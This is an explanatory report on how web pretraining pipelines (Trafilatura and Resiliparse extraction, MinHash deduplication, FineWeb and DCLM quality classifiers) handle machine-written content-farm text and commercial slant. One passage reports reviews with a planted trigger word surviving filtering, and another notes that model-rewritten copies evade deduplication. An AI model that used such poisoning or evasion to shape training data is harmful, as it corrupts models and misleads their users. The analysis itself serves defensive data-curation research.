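Trafilatura, which extracted the text for FineWeb, relies mostly on the labels that web designers put in a page's code. Barbaresi (2021) explains in *Trafilatura* that the program first deletes blocks whose labels mark them as clutter, such as "nav" for a navigation menu. It then looks for labels that usually mark the main text, such as "entry-content", and checks each block's type, length and density of links. If the result is too short, it runs two other extractors, readability and jusText, and generally keeps whichever result is much longer. If these methods all fail, it collects any stray text that looks useful.

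Resiliparse, the tool chosen for DCLM-baseline, has simpler rules. Its main-content mode removes navigation blocks, sidebars, footers, some advertisements and, where possible, invisible text, according to its *HTML2Text* manual page. *DataComp-LM* reports that on about 900,000 pages, Resiliparse kept about 10% more text than the other tool and ran roughly eight times as fast.

Extraction can change the slant of the surviving text if promotional passages and plain facts sit in different parts of the page.

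### Articles, product pages and forums

In *WCXB*, Murrough Foley (2026) tested 13 extractors on seven types of web page, comparing their output with a reference copy of each page's main text. The score, called F1, combines precision, the share of extracted words that belong to the main text, with recall, the share of the main text that the extractor recovered. If the main text has 300 words and an extractor returns 200, of which 150 are correct, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6.

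| Type of page | Pages tested | Median length of main text (characters) | Trafilatura F1 | Resiliparse F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 793 | 9,669 | 0.924 | 0.871 |
| Service page | 165 | 5,048 | 0.751 | 0.815 |
| Forum | 113 | 4,806 | 0.575 | 0.758 |
| Product | 119 | 2,095 | 0.562 | 0.608 |
| Shop category page | 117 | 3,076 | 0.518 | 0.586 |

Product pages often keep their content in structured data that visitors don't see, or spread it over several tabs. An extractor that reads only the visible page misses the structured data. The best tool in the test had an F1 score of only 0.67 on product pages. F1 falls when an extractor keeps clutter as well as when it misses content, so it doesn't measure the share of text that survives.

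Foley built the tool with the highest overall score, and a language model drafted the reference texts before one person checked them. But the gap between articles and product pages also appears for tools that Foley did not help build. *PACE* (2026), a study of news extraction, supports the good result for articles. In that study, Trafilatura recovered the body of news articles better than any other tool that needs no hand-written rules for each publisher.

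Text extraction should therefore keep almost all of a machine-written news story or air fryer guide, but it may drop part of a product listing's description or include unrelated text. Websites for plumbers and clinics, which make up a large share of machine-written sites, fall in between because their service pages divide the text into many separate sections.

#### Product specifications

Product specifications are usually in tables, which extractors handle very differently. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Extractor* that jusText generally drops tables. Trafilatura tries to preserve them but can lose cell contents, and Resiliparse keeps the contents but sometimes merges columns.

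The team then trained models on a mixture in which table-rich pages made up 20% of the text. On a test of questions about tables, the model trained on Resiliparse's output scored 11.9, compared with 3.7 for Trafilatura's and 1.6 for jusText's.

Removing a table could make a product listing more promotional. If an extractor drops an air fryer's wattage and capacity but keeps the paragraph that calls it "perfect for busy families", praise makes up a larger share of the remaining text. None of these studies measured that effect.

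#### Comments and reviews

Trafilatura looks for comment sections separately from the main text and includes them by default. Corpus builders can exclude them, as *RefinedGAW* (2026) did for its corpus of German academic websites. Resiliparse has a setting that treats comment sections as main content.

Foley found that some extractors treat any block with a comment label as clutter, so they delete the discussion that is a forum page's main content. Review blocks on shop pages may also be deleted if their code carries similar labels, but the benchmark has no separate score for them.

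The evidence also conflicts on which tool handles discussions better. Resiliparse did far better than Trafilatura on Foley's forum pages, but *AICC* (2025) reports a higher score for Trafilatura (0.575) than for Resiliparse (0.535) on a different set of forum and question-and-answer pages. The second test used a different scoring method, which may explain part of the disagreement.

A review has a better chance when an affiliate site quotes it inside an article, because the extractor then sees ordinary article text.

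#### Different extractors keep different pages

The choice of extractor also affects which pages pass the later filters. Li, Gardner and colleagues ran the DCLM-baseline pipeline on the same raw pages three times, once each with Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText. Of the pages that survived at least one run, 61% survived only one. In one experiment, combining the surviving pages from all three runs raised the total from 193 billion tokens to 283 billion.

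The differences were sometimes concentrated in particular sites. In about a quarter of domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor accounted for at least 60% of those pages. How many of a content farm's pages survive could therefore change considerably if the corpus builder switched extractors, even with the same quality filters.

Many pages, such as standalone reviews and one-line listings, yield too little text to be kept. *RefinedGAW* removed 58% of 1.88 billion captures because text extraction failed or produced fewer than 300 characters.

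### Exact deduplication

To find identical documents, a program runs each one through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts get the same number, and the program keeps one copy. Any change, even to a date or a comma, almost always produces a different number.

This simple test reduced RefinedGAW's 786 million extracted documents to 111 million, a cut of 86%. *Olmo 3* removed 66% of its documents the same way. Both corpora combine many crawls, so most of these copies probably came from repeat visits to the same page rather than from different sites carrying the same text.

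Exact matching rarely catches a description that many shops have copied, because each shop adds its own name, price or delivery terms.

### MinHash

MinHash, a method for finding near-copies, compares short runs of words. Penedo and colleagues used runs of five. The sentence "this air fryer cooks chips quickly and quietly" contains four such runs, and the first two are "this air fryer cooks chips" and "air fryer cooks chips quickly". The similarity of two documents, *s*, is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs that appear in either.

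Comparing every document with every other would take far too long, so the program gives each one a compact signature:

1. A hash function gives every five-word run a number that is effectively random.
2. The program keeps the smallest number in the document. Each run in a pair of documents is equally likely to have the smallest number of all, so the two documents get the same result with probability *s*.
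3. It repeats this with 112 different hash functions, which gives 112 numbers per document.
4. It splits the 112 numbers into 14 bands of eight. Two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one band.

The chance that a given number agrees is *s*, so the chance that all *r* numbers in a band agree is sʳ. The chance that a band fails is 1 − sʳ, and the chance that all *b* bands fail is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. This gives the formula:

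**Chance of a match = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ**

FineWeb sets *r* to 8 and *b* to 14. At a similarity of 0.75, s⁸ is about 0.100, so each band fails to match with a probability of 0.900. All 14 fail with a probability of 0.900¹⁴, or about 0.23, which leaves a 77% chance of a match. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb, which used 450 bands of 20 hashes.

| Similarity | Chance of a match, FineWeb | Chance of a match, RefinedWeb |
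|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% | Nearly 100% |

RefinedWeb's settings separate near-copies from other documents more sharply, but they require 9,000 numbers per document. Penedo and colleagues chose settings that leave more uncertainty around the threshold but need much less computation.

The program then groups the matches into clusters. If pages A and B both match page C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. FineWeb keeps one page from each cluster at random, so a page's slant doesn't affect whether it is kept.

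#### How much rewording escapes

Changing one word alters every run that contains it, so similarity falls by more than the proportion of words changed. A 100-word product description has 96 five-word runs. If a second seller copies it and changes one word in the middle, 91 runs stay the same and each version has five of its own. The similarity is 91 / 101, or about 0.90. The same calculation works for more changes if they are spread out.

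| Words changed out of 100 | Similarity | Chance of a match, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.1% |

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that MinHash effectively caught lightly paraphrased or reordered text. That fits the top of the table, but "lightly paraphrased" can mean that only a few words were changed. A model asked to reword a description would normally change far more than one word in ten.

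### The effect on each route

If fifty shops paste in a manufacturer's description and add little else, deduplication usually keeps only one of their pages. But MinHash compares whole pages, so if each shop adds 300 words of its own to a shared 100-word description, the similarity of any two pages is only about 0.14, and all fifty are likely to stay. The Olmo 3 team also ran a step that removes repeated passages within documents. They aimed it at boilerplate, but it could also cut a shared product description.

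Marketplaces and booking sites also repeat text from page to page. *MFAQ* (2021) gives the example of Tripadvisor hotel pages, where a question about airport shuttles differs only in the hotel's name. He and Govindan found that repetition within sites is common more generally. About a quarter of the recently crawled pages that had passed their length and quality filters shared more than half their content with other pages on the same site.

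Deduplication is more likely to remove a news story if a site reprints it than if the site rewrites it. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a paper on an Armenian corpus, reports that MinHash removed 22.4% of the Armenian news documents. The same settings removed only 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler, so the team attributes the duplication to Armenian news publishing rather than to the method. A content farm that uses a model to rewrite other outlets' reports avoids most of this removal.

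Deduplication mostly doesn't compare reviews with each other because they enter a corpus as parts of longer pages. A fake review copied word for word under twenty products would survive document-level deduplication if the pages were otherwise different.

Deduplication removes repeated text but leaves repeated opinions if they are worded differently. If an advertiser posts one article praising an air fryer on 1,000 sites, the pipeline may keep only one copy. But if 1,000 unrelated site owners each ask a model for a buying guide, and each guide ranks the same air fryer first in different words, the pipeline may keep all of them. Deduplication therefore removes more of the slant that advertisers spread by copying than of the slant that comes from a model's habits.

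Advertisers can cheaply get more of their text past deduplication by having a model write 1,000 versions of it. The operator of the 18 linked sites could likewise keep most of their 290,000 posts by having a model write each one from scratch. Deduplication would still remove some of this output, because models sometimes repeat themselves, especially when they write short texts from identical instructions.

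### Comparing meaning instead of wording

Semantic deduplication could in principle catch reworded copies. A program uses a language model to turn each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then groups documents with similar embeddings and removes those that are closer together than a chosen threshold.

The published deduplication steps for FineWeb, Olmo 3 and the large public corpus *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) compare only wording. Other developers may use semantic deduplication, particularly in private pipelines.

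Deduplicating by meaning might not reduce slant. Two guides to the same ten air fryers have similar meanings even if they recommend different brands, so a loose similarity threshold might remove disagreement along with repeated praise. A strict threshold would leave most independently written guides in place.

### One snapshot or all of them

A corpus builder also has to decide whether to look for copies only within each Common Crawl snapshot or across all of them. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all of FineWeb's snapshots together, starting with the newest. They kept a page from an older snapshot only if no newer snapshot held a near-copy. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens in total. Models trained on the result performed little better than models trained on the data without deduplication.

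To find out why, the team took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text that had survived deduplication and another on the text that had been removed. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted passages. This is probably because good pages tend to stay online, so the newer snapshots already contained most of them.

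Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models, so the team chose that method. They suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing the last few copies of a page can do harm.

The drawback of this choice is repetition. When the team tested keeping only one document per web address, the 20 trillion tokens shrank to 5.6 trillion, so repeat visits to the same addresses had supplied over 70% of the text.

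How often a page repeats depends on how long it stays online and how often the crawler returns. A listing for a used air fryer that sells within a week can appear in one or two snapshots at most. FineWeb's 96 snapshots cover about 11 years, or nearly nine a year, so a buying guide that stays up for three years could appear in about 25. Old human-written pages repeat the most in FineWeb, which ends in 2024, but machine-written guides will repeat as often in later corpora if they stay online.

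Other builders combined these methods differently. Hojel and colleagues removed exact copies across all 101 snapshots but ran MinHash only within each one. This keeps only one copy of an unchanged page, but it can keep every version of a page whose owner has a model refresh it each month. The Olmo 3 team removed exact copies from the whole corpus, then split the remaining documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each part separately, which removed another 24%. If the split was random, up to 32 near-copies of one article could survive, one in each part.

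*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) compared pages across crawls and always kept the newest version. Less than 20% of the pages from around 2020 remained. Keeping the newest version would favour machine-edited text wherever a site owner has used a model to make small changes to an older page.

Like K2-V2, *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, gives more weight to documents that had more near-copies. But it caps the weight for very large clusters of copies, which it treats as a sign of spam or boilerplate. A press release that an operator pasted across thousands of sites might therefore gain little more weight than one that a few dozen sites copied.

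## How quality filters treat fluent machine-written text

For most of the text left after deduplication, quality filters determine what is kept. A language model's output is usually grammatical, tidy and complete, so filters that measure those properties could remove a smaller share of it than of ordinary web text. Tests have found this for some pipelines and kinds of page, but not for others.

### Rules tuned on the older web

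FineWeb's rule-based filters start with earlier rules written for the language model Gopher. These check features such as a page's length, its repetition and how many common English words it contains. Penedo and colleagues then added most of C4's rules. They left out the C4 rule that improved the trained model most on its own, because it would have removed about 30% of all tokens.

To find further rules, the team returned to the 2013 snapshot from their deduplication experiment and compared the version deduplicated on its own with the poorer one deduplicated against all newer snapshots. They calculated over 50 statistics for both versions and looked for values that were more common in the poorer one, which gave them 16 candidate rules. They tested these by training models on filtered text from a 2019 snapshot, and kept the three that raised benchmark scores most.

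Both snapshots predate ChatGPT, so these rules target faults common on the older web. A model asked for an air fryer guide rarely produces a page of unconnected keywords, so the guide should pass most of the rules regardless of its content.

### Classifiers trained with help from chatbots

FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from ratings that a language model gave. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, rate 460,000 web pages for their value in teaching schoolchildren. A page could earn up to five points, one for each of these criteria:

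- It gives some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements and promotional material.
- It addresses education more directly, though perhaps in a disorganised or superficial way.
- It is coherent and introduces concepts from the school curriculum, like a basic tutorial.
- It has a clear and consistent style, like a textbook chapter.
- It reasons in detail, is easy to follow and contains nothing off the subject.

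The team trained a much smaller classifier on 410,000 of these ratings to score all of FineWeb. On the remaining 50,000 pages, it reached an F1 score of 82% at identifying those that Llama had given at least three points. That figure measures agreement with Llama, whose ratings may be wrong.

None of the five criteria covers accuracy, authorship or favouritism. A guide that explains how moving hot air browns food might earn three points and enter FineWeb-Edu, even if it ends by recommending one brand. A bare ranking of ten products probably would not. Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, also released a version with a two-point cut-off, which holds 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many as FineWeb-Edu.

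DCLM-baseline's classifier has a more direct link to chatbots. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a model that identifies text resembling a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Its inputs are words and pairs of neighbouring words, so phrases that GPT-4 uses often should raise a page's score, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The link is less direct for FineWeb-Edu. Its criteria describe orderly, patient explanation, which is how chatbots tend to write by default. Llama may also have rated text that resembled its own more highly. Both points are inferences, because the builders did not compare human and machine-written pages on the same subjects.

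DCLM-baseline's classifier favors some kinds of writing that rarely resemble a chatbot's usual answer, as well as polite explanation. When Wettig and colleagues applied it to a large corpus, comment sections rose from 8.3% of the text to 12.4%, and creative writing rose from 1.9% to 5.4%.

A quality filter's bias toward chatbot-like text would matter more in corpora that repeat their highest-scoring pages, as Olmo 3's does. A small difference in score near the cut-off for repetition could change a page's weight considerably.

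### A test with deliberately faulty prose

Zhang and colleagues tested public pipelines on machine-generated text that they knew to be bad. They collected 2,000 responses from a service that feeds crawlers deliberately false material, and classified 968 of them as prose. Three annotators checked 158 of the prose documents by hand and found at least one defect in 69.6%. About 63% contained broken logic and 42% stated a fabricated fact.

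The team then ran the prose through its own reproductions of the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline pipelines. For comparison, it did the same with 1,904 unfiltered responses from Common Crawl's 2026 snapshots, 2,000 pages of real technical documentation and 2,000 documents already in FineWeb.

| Text | Survives FineWeb | Survives C4 | Survives DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty machine-generated prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
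| Raw Common Crawl, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw Common Crawl, English pages | 33.2% | 46.8% | Not given |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Among raw crawl pages that pass the language filter, FineWeb keeps 33.2%, compared with 13.0% of the faulty prose. C4 keeps the two at similar rates. When pages in all languages are counted, both pipelines keep a larger share of the faulty prose than of the raw crawl, because they discard pages in other languages and only 28.1% of the raw crawl is in English.

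DCLM-baseline's figures are too low to rank different kinds of text. A rate of 0.1% is about one document in 968, and the raw crawl's 0.2% is three or four in 1,904. Even among text that had already passed FineWeb's filters, only 1.2% survived. The near-zero result for faulty prose is therefore not evidence that this pipeline is good at recognising it.

None of the three pipelines removed the prose for its errors. A single rule, meant to exclude pages that are not ordinary prose, accounted for 97.2% of the removals, and it removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. FineWeb kept 27 of the 158 documents that the annotators had checked, and 23 of those 27 (85%) were defective, compared with 70% before filtering. The sample is too small to show that filtering raised the rate.

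#### How close this comes to a content farm

Most of the faulty prose imitates software manuals, so it is a poor stand-in for content-farm text. Zhang and colleagues classed 41 of 50 sampled documents as technical documentation and seven as news. FineWeb kept only 1.6% of the documentation-style text, so most of what it kept must have been other kinds of text.

The published figures imply that very roughly 65% of that remainder survived. If 82% of the collection is documentation and 1.6% of it survives, documentation contributes about 1.3 points of the overall 13.0%. The other 11.7 points must come from the remaining 18% of the collection. That 18% share is based on only nine documents in a sample of 50. If the true share of other prose were 30%, its survival rate would be about 40%, still above the 33.2% for ordinary English pages.

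Some of that advantage exists because the service sends plain text, which needs no extraction, while an ordinary web page can lose its main text before the rules apply. A content farm's article is surrounded by menus and advertisements like any other page. The estimate suggests that fluent machine-written news passes FineWeb's rules easily once an extractor has recovered it, but nobody has run the same test on articles from real content farms.

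#### Other signs that filters check form

The result for code is clearer, because code pipelines do not remove code for its technical style. The StarCoder2 code pipeline kept 93.6% of the service's faulty code and 95.0% of real code from public repositories. Of the service's code that annotators had checked, 66.5% was defective before filtering and 65.2% after.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 445 film reviews in which attackers had planted a trigger, a rare word meant to make a trained model misbehave. All three text pipelines kept the altered reviews exactly as often as the originals. A fake review that differs from an honest one only in its claims should be at least as hard for these filters to catch.

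Page format can affect whether generated text passes a quality filter more than wording does. In tests that changed only the page format and kept the same source of generated text, survival rates changed greatly, and each pipeline responded to different features. A survival rate measured on one site's pages may therefore not hold for a site with a different layout.

A search of the released version of FineWeb supports the accuracy of the reproduced pipelines. The team searched two snapshots, with more than 443 million documents, for text from a crawler tarpit. Common Crawl had captured 36 of the tarpit's pages in those snapshots, and one of them was in FineWeb. The reproduced pipeline had kept 3.0% of archived pages from the same tarpit, and at that rate it would keep about one page in 36.

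### Why a high score doesn't guarantee survival

When Zhang and colleagues applied DCLM-baseline's classifier on its own to a collection of faulty prose, 42.6% of it scored above the cut-off, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. The full pipeline, however, removed all but about one document in the collection.

The order of the steps explains much of this, because rules and deduplication come before the classifier and a document that fails a rule never receives a score. The 42.6% equals about 410 documents. If 18% of the collection was not documentation, that part could have supplied at most about 175 of them. The other 235 or more would have been technical documentation, which the rules remove almost completely.

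The 42.6% figure therefore can't be applied to machine-written news or buying guides. The classifier may have scored software manuals highly because they resemble GPT-4's answers to programming questions, and it may score a bland celebrity article quite differently.

A high score isn't reliable evidence of fluent writing. The same classifier passed 89.7% of the output of another tarpit, which consisted of strings of words, titles and links with no article. The earlier steps removed all of those pages. A classifier trained on one kind of good text can give unpredictable scores to text unlike its training examples, and developers rely on the rules to remove such material first.

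FineWeb-Edu's classifier also gave the faulty prose a slightly higher average score than ordinary FineWeb text, 1.21 against 1.14. But both averages are far below the cut-off of 3 for inclusion in FineWeb-Edu, so the small difference between them is little help in predicting which documents would be kept.

Filters that keep text with low perplexity, meaning that a simple language model can easily predict its wording, could favour machine-written text more consistently. Some corpora, including the multilingual CC-100, use such filters. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the faulty prose had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb. Because Binoculars relies on the same predictability, these filters would tend to keep the text it flags.

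### Machine-written sites that have passed the rules

DeGenTWeb, the system that classifies whole sites, provides more direct evidence on real websites. Before DeGenTWeb scores a page, He and Govindan check the page's length, apply the quality rules of the Dolma corpus and discard pages that mostly repeat others on the same site. Dolma's rules reject text with heavy repetition, too few common English words or too many list items. The table shows the share of all sampled pages left after each step.

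| Pages left after | Common Crawl, 2014 | Common Crawl, 2020 to July 2026 | Bing results, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for English text | 62.2% | 92.1% | 84.7% |
| Requiring 200 tokens | 23.2% | 32.0% | 49.9% |
| Applying Dolma's rules | 18.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Removing pages that mostly repeat others | 15.3% | 20.7% | 39.6% |

In the recent crawl, the length requirement removes far more pages than Dolma's rules do. Among pages that meet the length requirement, 85% of those in the recent crawl pass the rules, compared with 89% of those from the search results and 79% of those from 2014. The increase since 2014 is consistent with machine-written pages passing more easily than human ones, but web design also changed over those years. The team does not report losses separately for machine-written pages, so the table can't show whether they pass more easily.

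Every site that DeGenTWeb classifies has 15 pages that passed these steps, so the machine-written sites it finds have already passed rules like those corpus builders use. Its estimates of the share of machine-written sites describe the text that reaches a quality classifier better than they describe the web as a whole.

The estimates still don't measure what share of training text is machine-written. DeGenTWeb counts each site once, however many pages it has, and applies no quality classifier. It also looks for repetition only within each site, whereas a corpus builder would also remove copies across sites.

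### Which kinds of page the classifiers keep

The two classifiers treat the four routes very differently. Wettig and colleagues sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl into 24 formats, such as product pages and tutorials, and separately into 24 topics. They used a large Llama model to label sample pages, then trained small classifiers on those labels to sort the whole corpus. The text had already passed rule-based filters and deduplication.

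The team then selected the highest-scoring documents under each quality classifier until it had about 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the corpus. Its figures give each format's share of the text before and after selection. An approximate survival rate follows from them:

**Survival rate of a format = 15% × share after selection / share before selection**

FineWeb-Edu's classifier reduced product pages from 11.5% of the corpus to 4.1%. Since it kept about 15% of all text, about 5% of the text on product pages survived (15% × 4.1 / 11.5).

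| Format | Share before | Share after FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Share after DCLM's classifier | Approximate survival rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 63% and 29% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 28% and 21% |
| Listicle | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 14% and 15% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 11% and 7% |
| Press release or company news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 11% and 3% |
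| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 5% and 4% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2% and 9% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3% and 10% |

Of the four routes, search-optimised pages survive filtering most often. How-to guides survive at well above the average rate of 15%, and "best of" lists at about the average. News articles survive somewhat less often, and product pages lose about 95% of their text under both the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers. The choice of classifier matters most for reviews, which survive about six times as often under DCLM's as under FineWeb-Edu's.

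These rates mostly describe human writing, because the pages come from the same pool as DCLM-baseline, which ends around the release of ChatGPT. They show how the classifiers treat a given kind of page, but machine-written pages of that kind may do better or worse.

The format classifier labels a page using only its text and web address. The "knowledge article" label is meant for neutral writing from reputable or moderated sources, but a content farm's explainer in an encyclopaedic tone could also receive it. The explainer would then be counted under the most favoured format in the table, not under news.

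#### Topic matters as well

Filtering by quality also changes the mix of topics in the corpus. Home and hobbies, the topic that includes household appliances, fell from 5.9% of the text to 3.0% under FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 2.4% under DCLM's. Both classifiers therefore select against the subject of an air fryer guide, although they favour its format. Health rose from 6.5% to 14.3% under FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Politics rose from 7.9% to 12.4% under DCLM's, but only to 8.5% under FineWeb-Edu's.

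Penedo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped samples of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by subject. Education and a group covering history, culture and politics made up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, while business, entertainment and travel made up a smaller share. Based on topic alone, political writing is more likely to pass these classifiers than writing about most consumer products.

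#### Style within a format

Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of each classifier's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it selects. For each classifier, they trained a model on documents chosen at random to match that mix. This recovered 84% of the improvement in average benchmark scores for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but only 35% for DCLM's.

DCLM's classifier therefore depends more than FineWeb-Edu's on differences between documents of the same kind. If two sites publish air fryer guides, one in GPT-4's style and one in a personal voice, DCLM's classifier is more likely to score them differently. The results do not show that the guide in GPT-4's style would score higher, because the team did not examine which features within a format raised the score.

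Developers can also set the mix of training data directly. One team trained 512 small models on different mixtures of formats to predict the best mixture for two common benchmarks. The predicted mixture contained 20.3% tutorials, 5.7 times their share of the corpus. It almost doubled the share of listicles, halved that of product pages and included almost no user reviews. Combining such mixtures of topics and formats with FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised average accuracy from 54.2% to 56.2%, which gives developers a reason to adopt them.

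A developer who wants better benchmark scores could give more weight to how-to guides from 2026 without knowing how many of them a model wrote. These are the kind of pages for which He and Govindan found machine-written sites in many Bing results.

### ChatGPT's favourite words in FineWeb

Hugging Face trained 192 models, two for each of FineWeb's 96 snapshots, on text that had passed basic filtering and deduplication. Models trained on the latest snapshots did unusually well. The company suspected that text from ChatGPT might explain part of the difference, so it looked for signs of machine-written text in FineWeb.

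One study counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "it's important to note", because no detector was considered reliable. Their frequency stayed roughly constant up to a snapshot from early 2023 and then rose steeply. People also use these phrases, and many machine-written pages contain none of them, so the count can't show what share of pages is machine-written. But the spread of ChatGPT is a more likely explanation for the rise than a sudden change in how often human writers use all seven.

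Hugging Face concluded that the test could not show whether machine-written text had improved the newer snapshots, but that the text did not seem to harm them drastically. It added that this might not hold for much larger training runs. The benchmarks it used test knowledge, reasoning and common sense. A model could do just as well on them after learning to recommend one brand of air fryer, so a developer who selects data by these scores would see no sign of the slant.

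### What developers do about machine-written text

Zhang and colleagues list the stages in the published recipes for C4, FineWeb and DCLM-baseline. None of the three uses an AI-text detector or otherwise removes pages because a model wrote them. FineWeb blocks some websites, but its blocklist covers adult content. Commercial developers may do more, but the team tested no private pipeline.

NVIDIA's published approach adds machine-written text by having a model rephrase some of the text it collects. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, also combined several classifiers and relied less on rule-based filters. They wanted to keep more of the web than FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-baseline do, because long training runs need more data. SK Telecom is one of the developers that use the corpus.

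Each of these choices could affect slant. Relaxing the rules leaves more of the selection to classifiers, so any preference they have for chatbot-like text matters more. Rephrasing can turn a badly written page into good training text while keeping its claims, so a clumsy advertisement might have more influence than it otherwise would. The model that does the rephrasing may also add patterns of its own. Su and colleagues designed the method to improve accuracy and data volume, not to study these possible effects.

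Cost may be one reason public pipelines don't check for machine authorship. At the prices He and Govindan give, Pangram's commercial detector costs about seven US cents a page, so checking the 9.7 billion documents left in Olmo 3's pool after deduplication would cost around $650 million. The Binoculars detector would cost about $2 million, but it misses most text from several recent models. A large customer could presumably negotiate a lower price for Pangram or run a free detector on its own computers, so cost alone doesn't rule out such a filter.

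A filter for machine-written text would also discard human-written documents by mistake. At the false-alarm rate that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on old English pages, it would discard hundreds of millions of them from a pool the size of Olmo 3's. It would remove accurate machine-written pages along with poor ones, and benchmark scores give little reason to accept that loss.

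Blocking whole websites would take less work than filtering individual pages. A developer could exclude the sites on NewsGuard's list, or groups of sites that share an advertising account. But NewsGuard's list is far from complete, and operators can move to new domains faster than anyone can list them.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers verify factual claims, test code and consider where their data comes from. Fact-checking would catch some of the false stories that content farms publish about companies. It would do much less to reduce slant, because a thousand guides can recommend the same air fryer without containing any false statements.

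## Commercial slant and the amount needed to shift a model

A buying guide that remains after curation can favour a product for several reasons. Its publisher may sell the product or earn a commission on it. The guide may praise everything it describes, as sales writing usually does. Or the model that wrote it may tend to name certain brands, regardless of who requested the guide. When a corpus mixes text from thousands of publishers, some of these leanings cancel out and others add up.

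### Lists that promote their publisher

An air fryer maker can publish a list of the "ten best air fryers" that puts its own model first and describes nine rivals fairly enough to look impartial. The list has full paragraphs and a common format, so it should pass quality filters about as easily as an independent one.

Rival makers can do the same. If ten makers publish 100 lists each, every brand comes first on 100 of the 1,000 lists, and none gains an advantage. If one maker publishes 300 lists while the other nine still publish 100 each, its brand comes first on 25% of the lists and each rival's on about 8%. The remaining slant reflects differences in marketing effort. In a small market where only one seller publishes such lists, no rival lists offset the slant.

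Slants in affiliate reviews may cancel out less. If one brand offers a higher commission than its rivals, thousands of unrelated affiliates have the same reason to rank it first. This argument relies only on incentives, not on any measurement of affiliate pages.

Most evidence on self-promoting lists concerns live search answers. One list can change such an answer if it ranks high in search, but in pretraining it is a single document among billions. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) cites earlier work in which retrieved pages affected small brands more than the model's prior preferences did. A small company's success in live search is therefore weak evidence of what its lists would achieve through training.

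Trained preferences still matter when a chatbot can search the web. In a spot check, Parikh asked Claude Opus 5.5 for recommendations in 42 product categories with web search available, and the model did not search in any of them. The check covered only one model and very short questions.

### Praise for whatever is on sale

Machine-written pages have a more positive tone than other pages. Dolezal and colleagues scored the first 500 characters of each page with a sentiment classifier trained on tweets. Pages that a model had written or helped to write had an average positive score of 0.704, compared with 0.340 for the rest. Months with more machine-written text also had a larger share of positive pages, with a correlation of 0.56 over 33 months. That correlation is weaker evidence than the gap between pages, because any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate.

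Part of the gap may arise because machine-written sites are more often businesses and less often personal sites, and business pages tend to be more cheerful than personal ones, whoever writes them. Dolezal and colleagues did not compare pages of the same kind or look at product text separately. Reviews may not follow the same pattern, since machine-written ones have higher star ratings in some studies, but another found slightly lower ratings after AI releases.

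Praise becomes slant when some brands have many more pages than others. If every air fryer page calls its product excellent, a model may learn to describe air fryers warmly and mention few drawbacks, but that praise alone does not teach it to prefer one brand.

Dolezal and colleagues also found that machine-written pages resembled each other more in meaning than other pages did. Their average similarity was 0.070, a third higher than the 0.053 for other pages. Both values are low, as expected for pages on random subjects. The difference could arise because models make similar choices for unrelated site owners, or because owners use models for a narrower range of subjects.

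### The brands that models choose

Tests of brand preference measure those choices directly. In the main part of Parikh's study, 102 models answered short questions about the same 42 categories. When asked only to name a running shoe brand, the models most often answered Nike. When asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, they most often chose Brooks. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories. It changed from Chrome to Firefox, from Google to DuckDuckGo and from Walmart to Aldi.

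The models largely moved to the same new brand. The most common brand made up 76% of answers to the naming question and 60% to 69% of answers to each question that asked for a choice or recommendation. The shift also appeared in models from all 12 developers with at least three models in the test. A site owner who switches to another company's chatbot may therefore publish the same preference as before.

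In one category, a developer's models favored its own product. Anthropic's models recommended Claude as an AI assistant in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other developers' models. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

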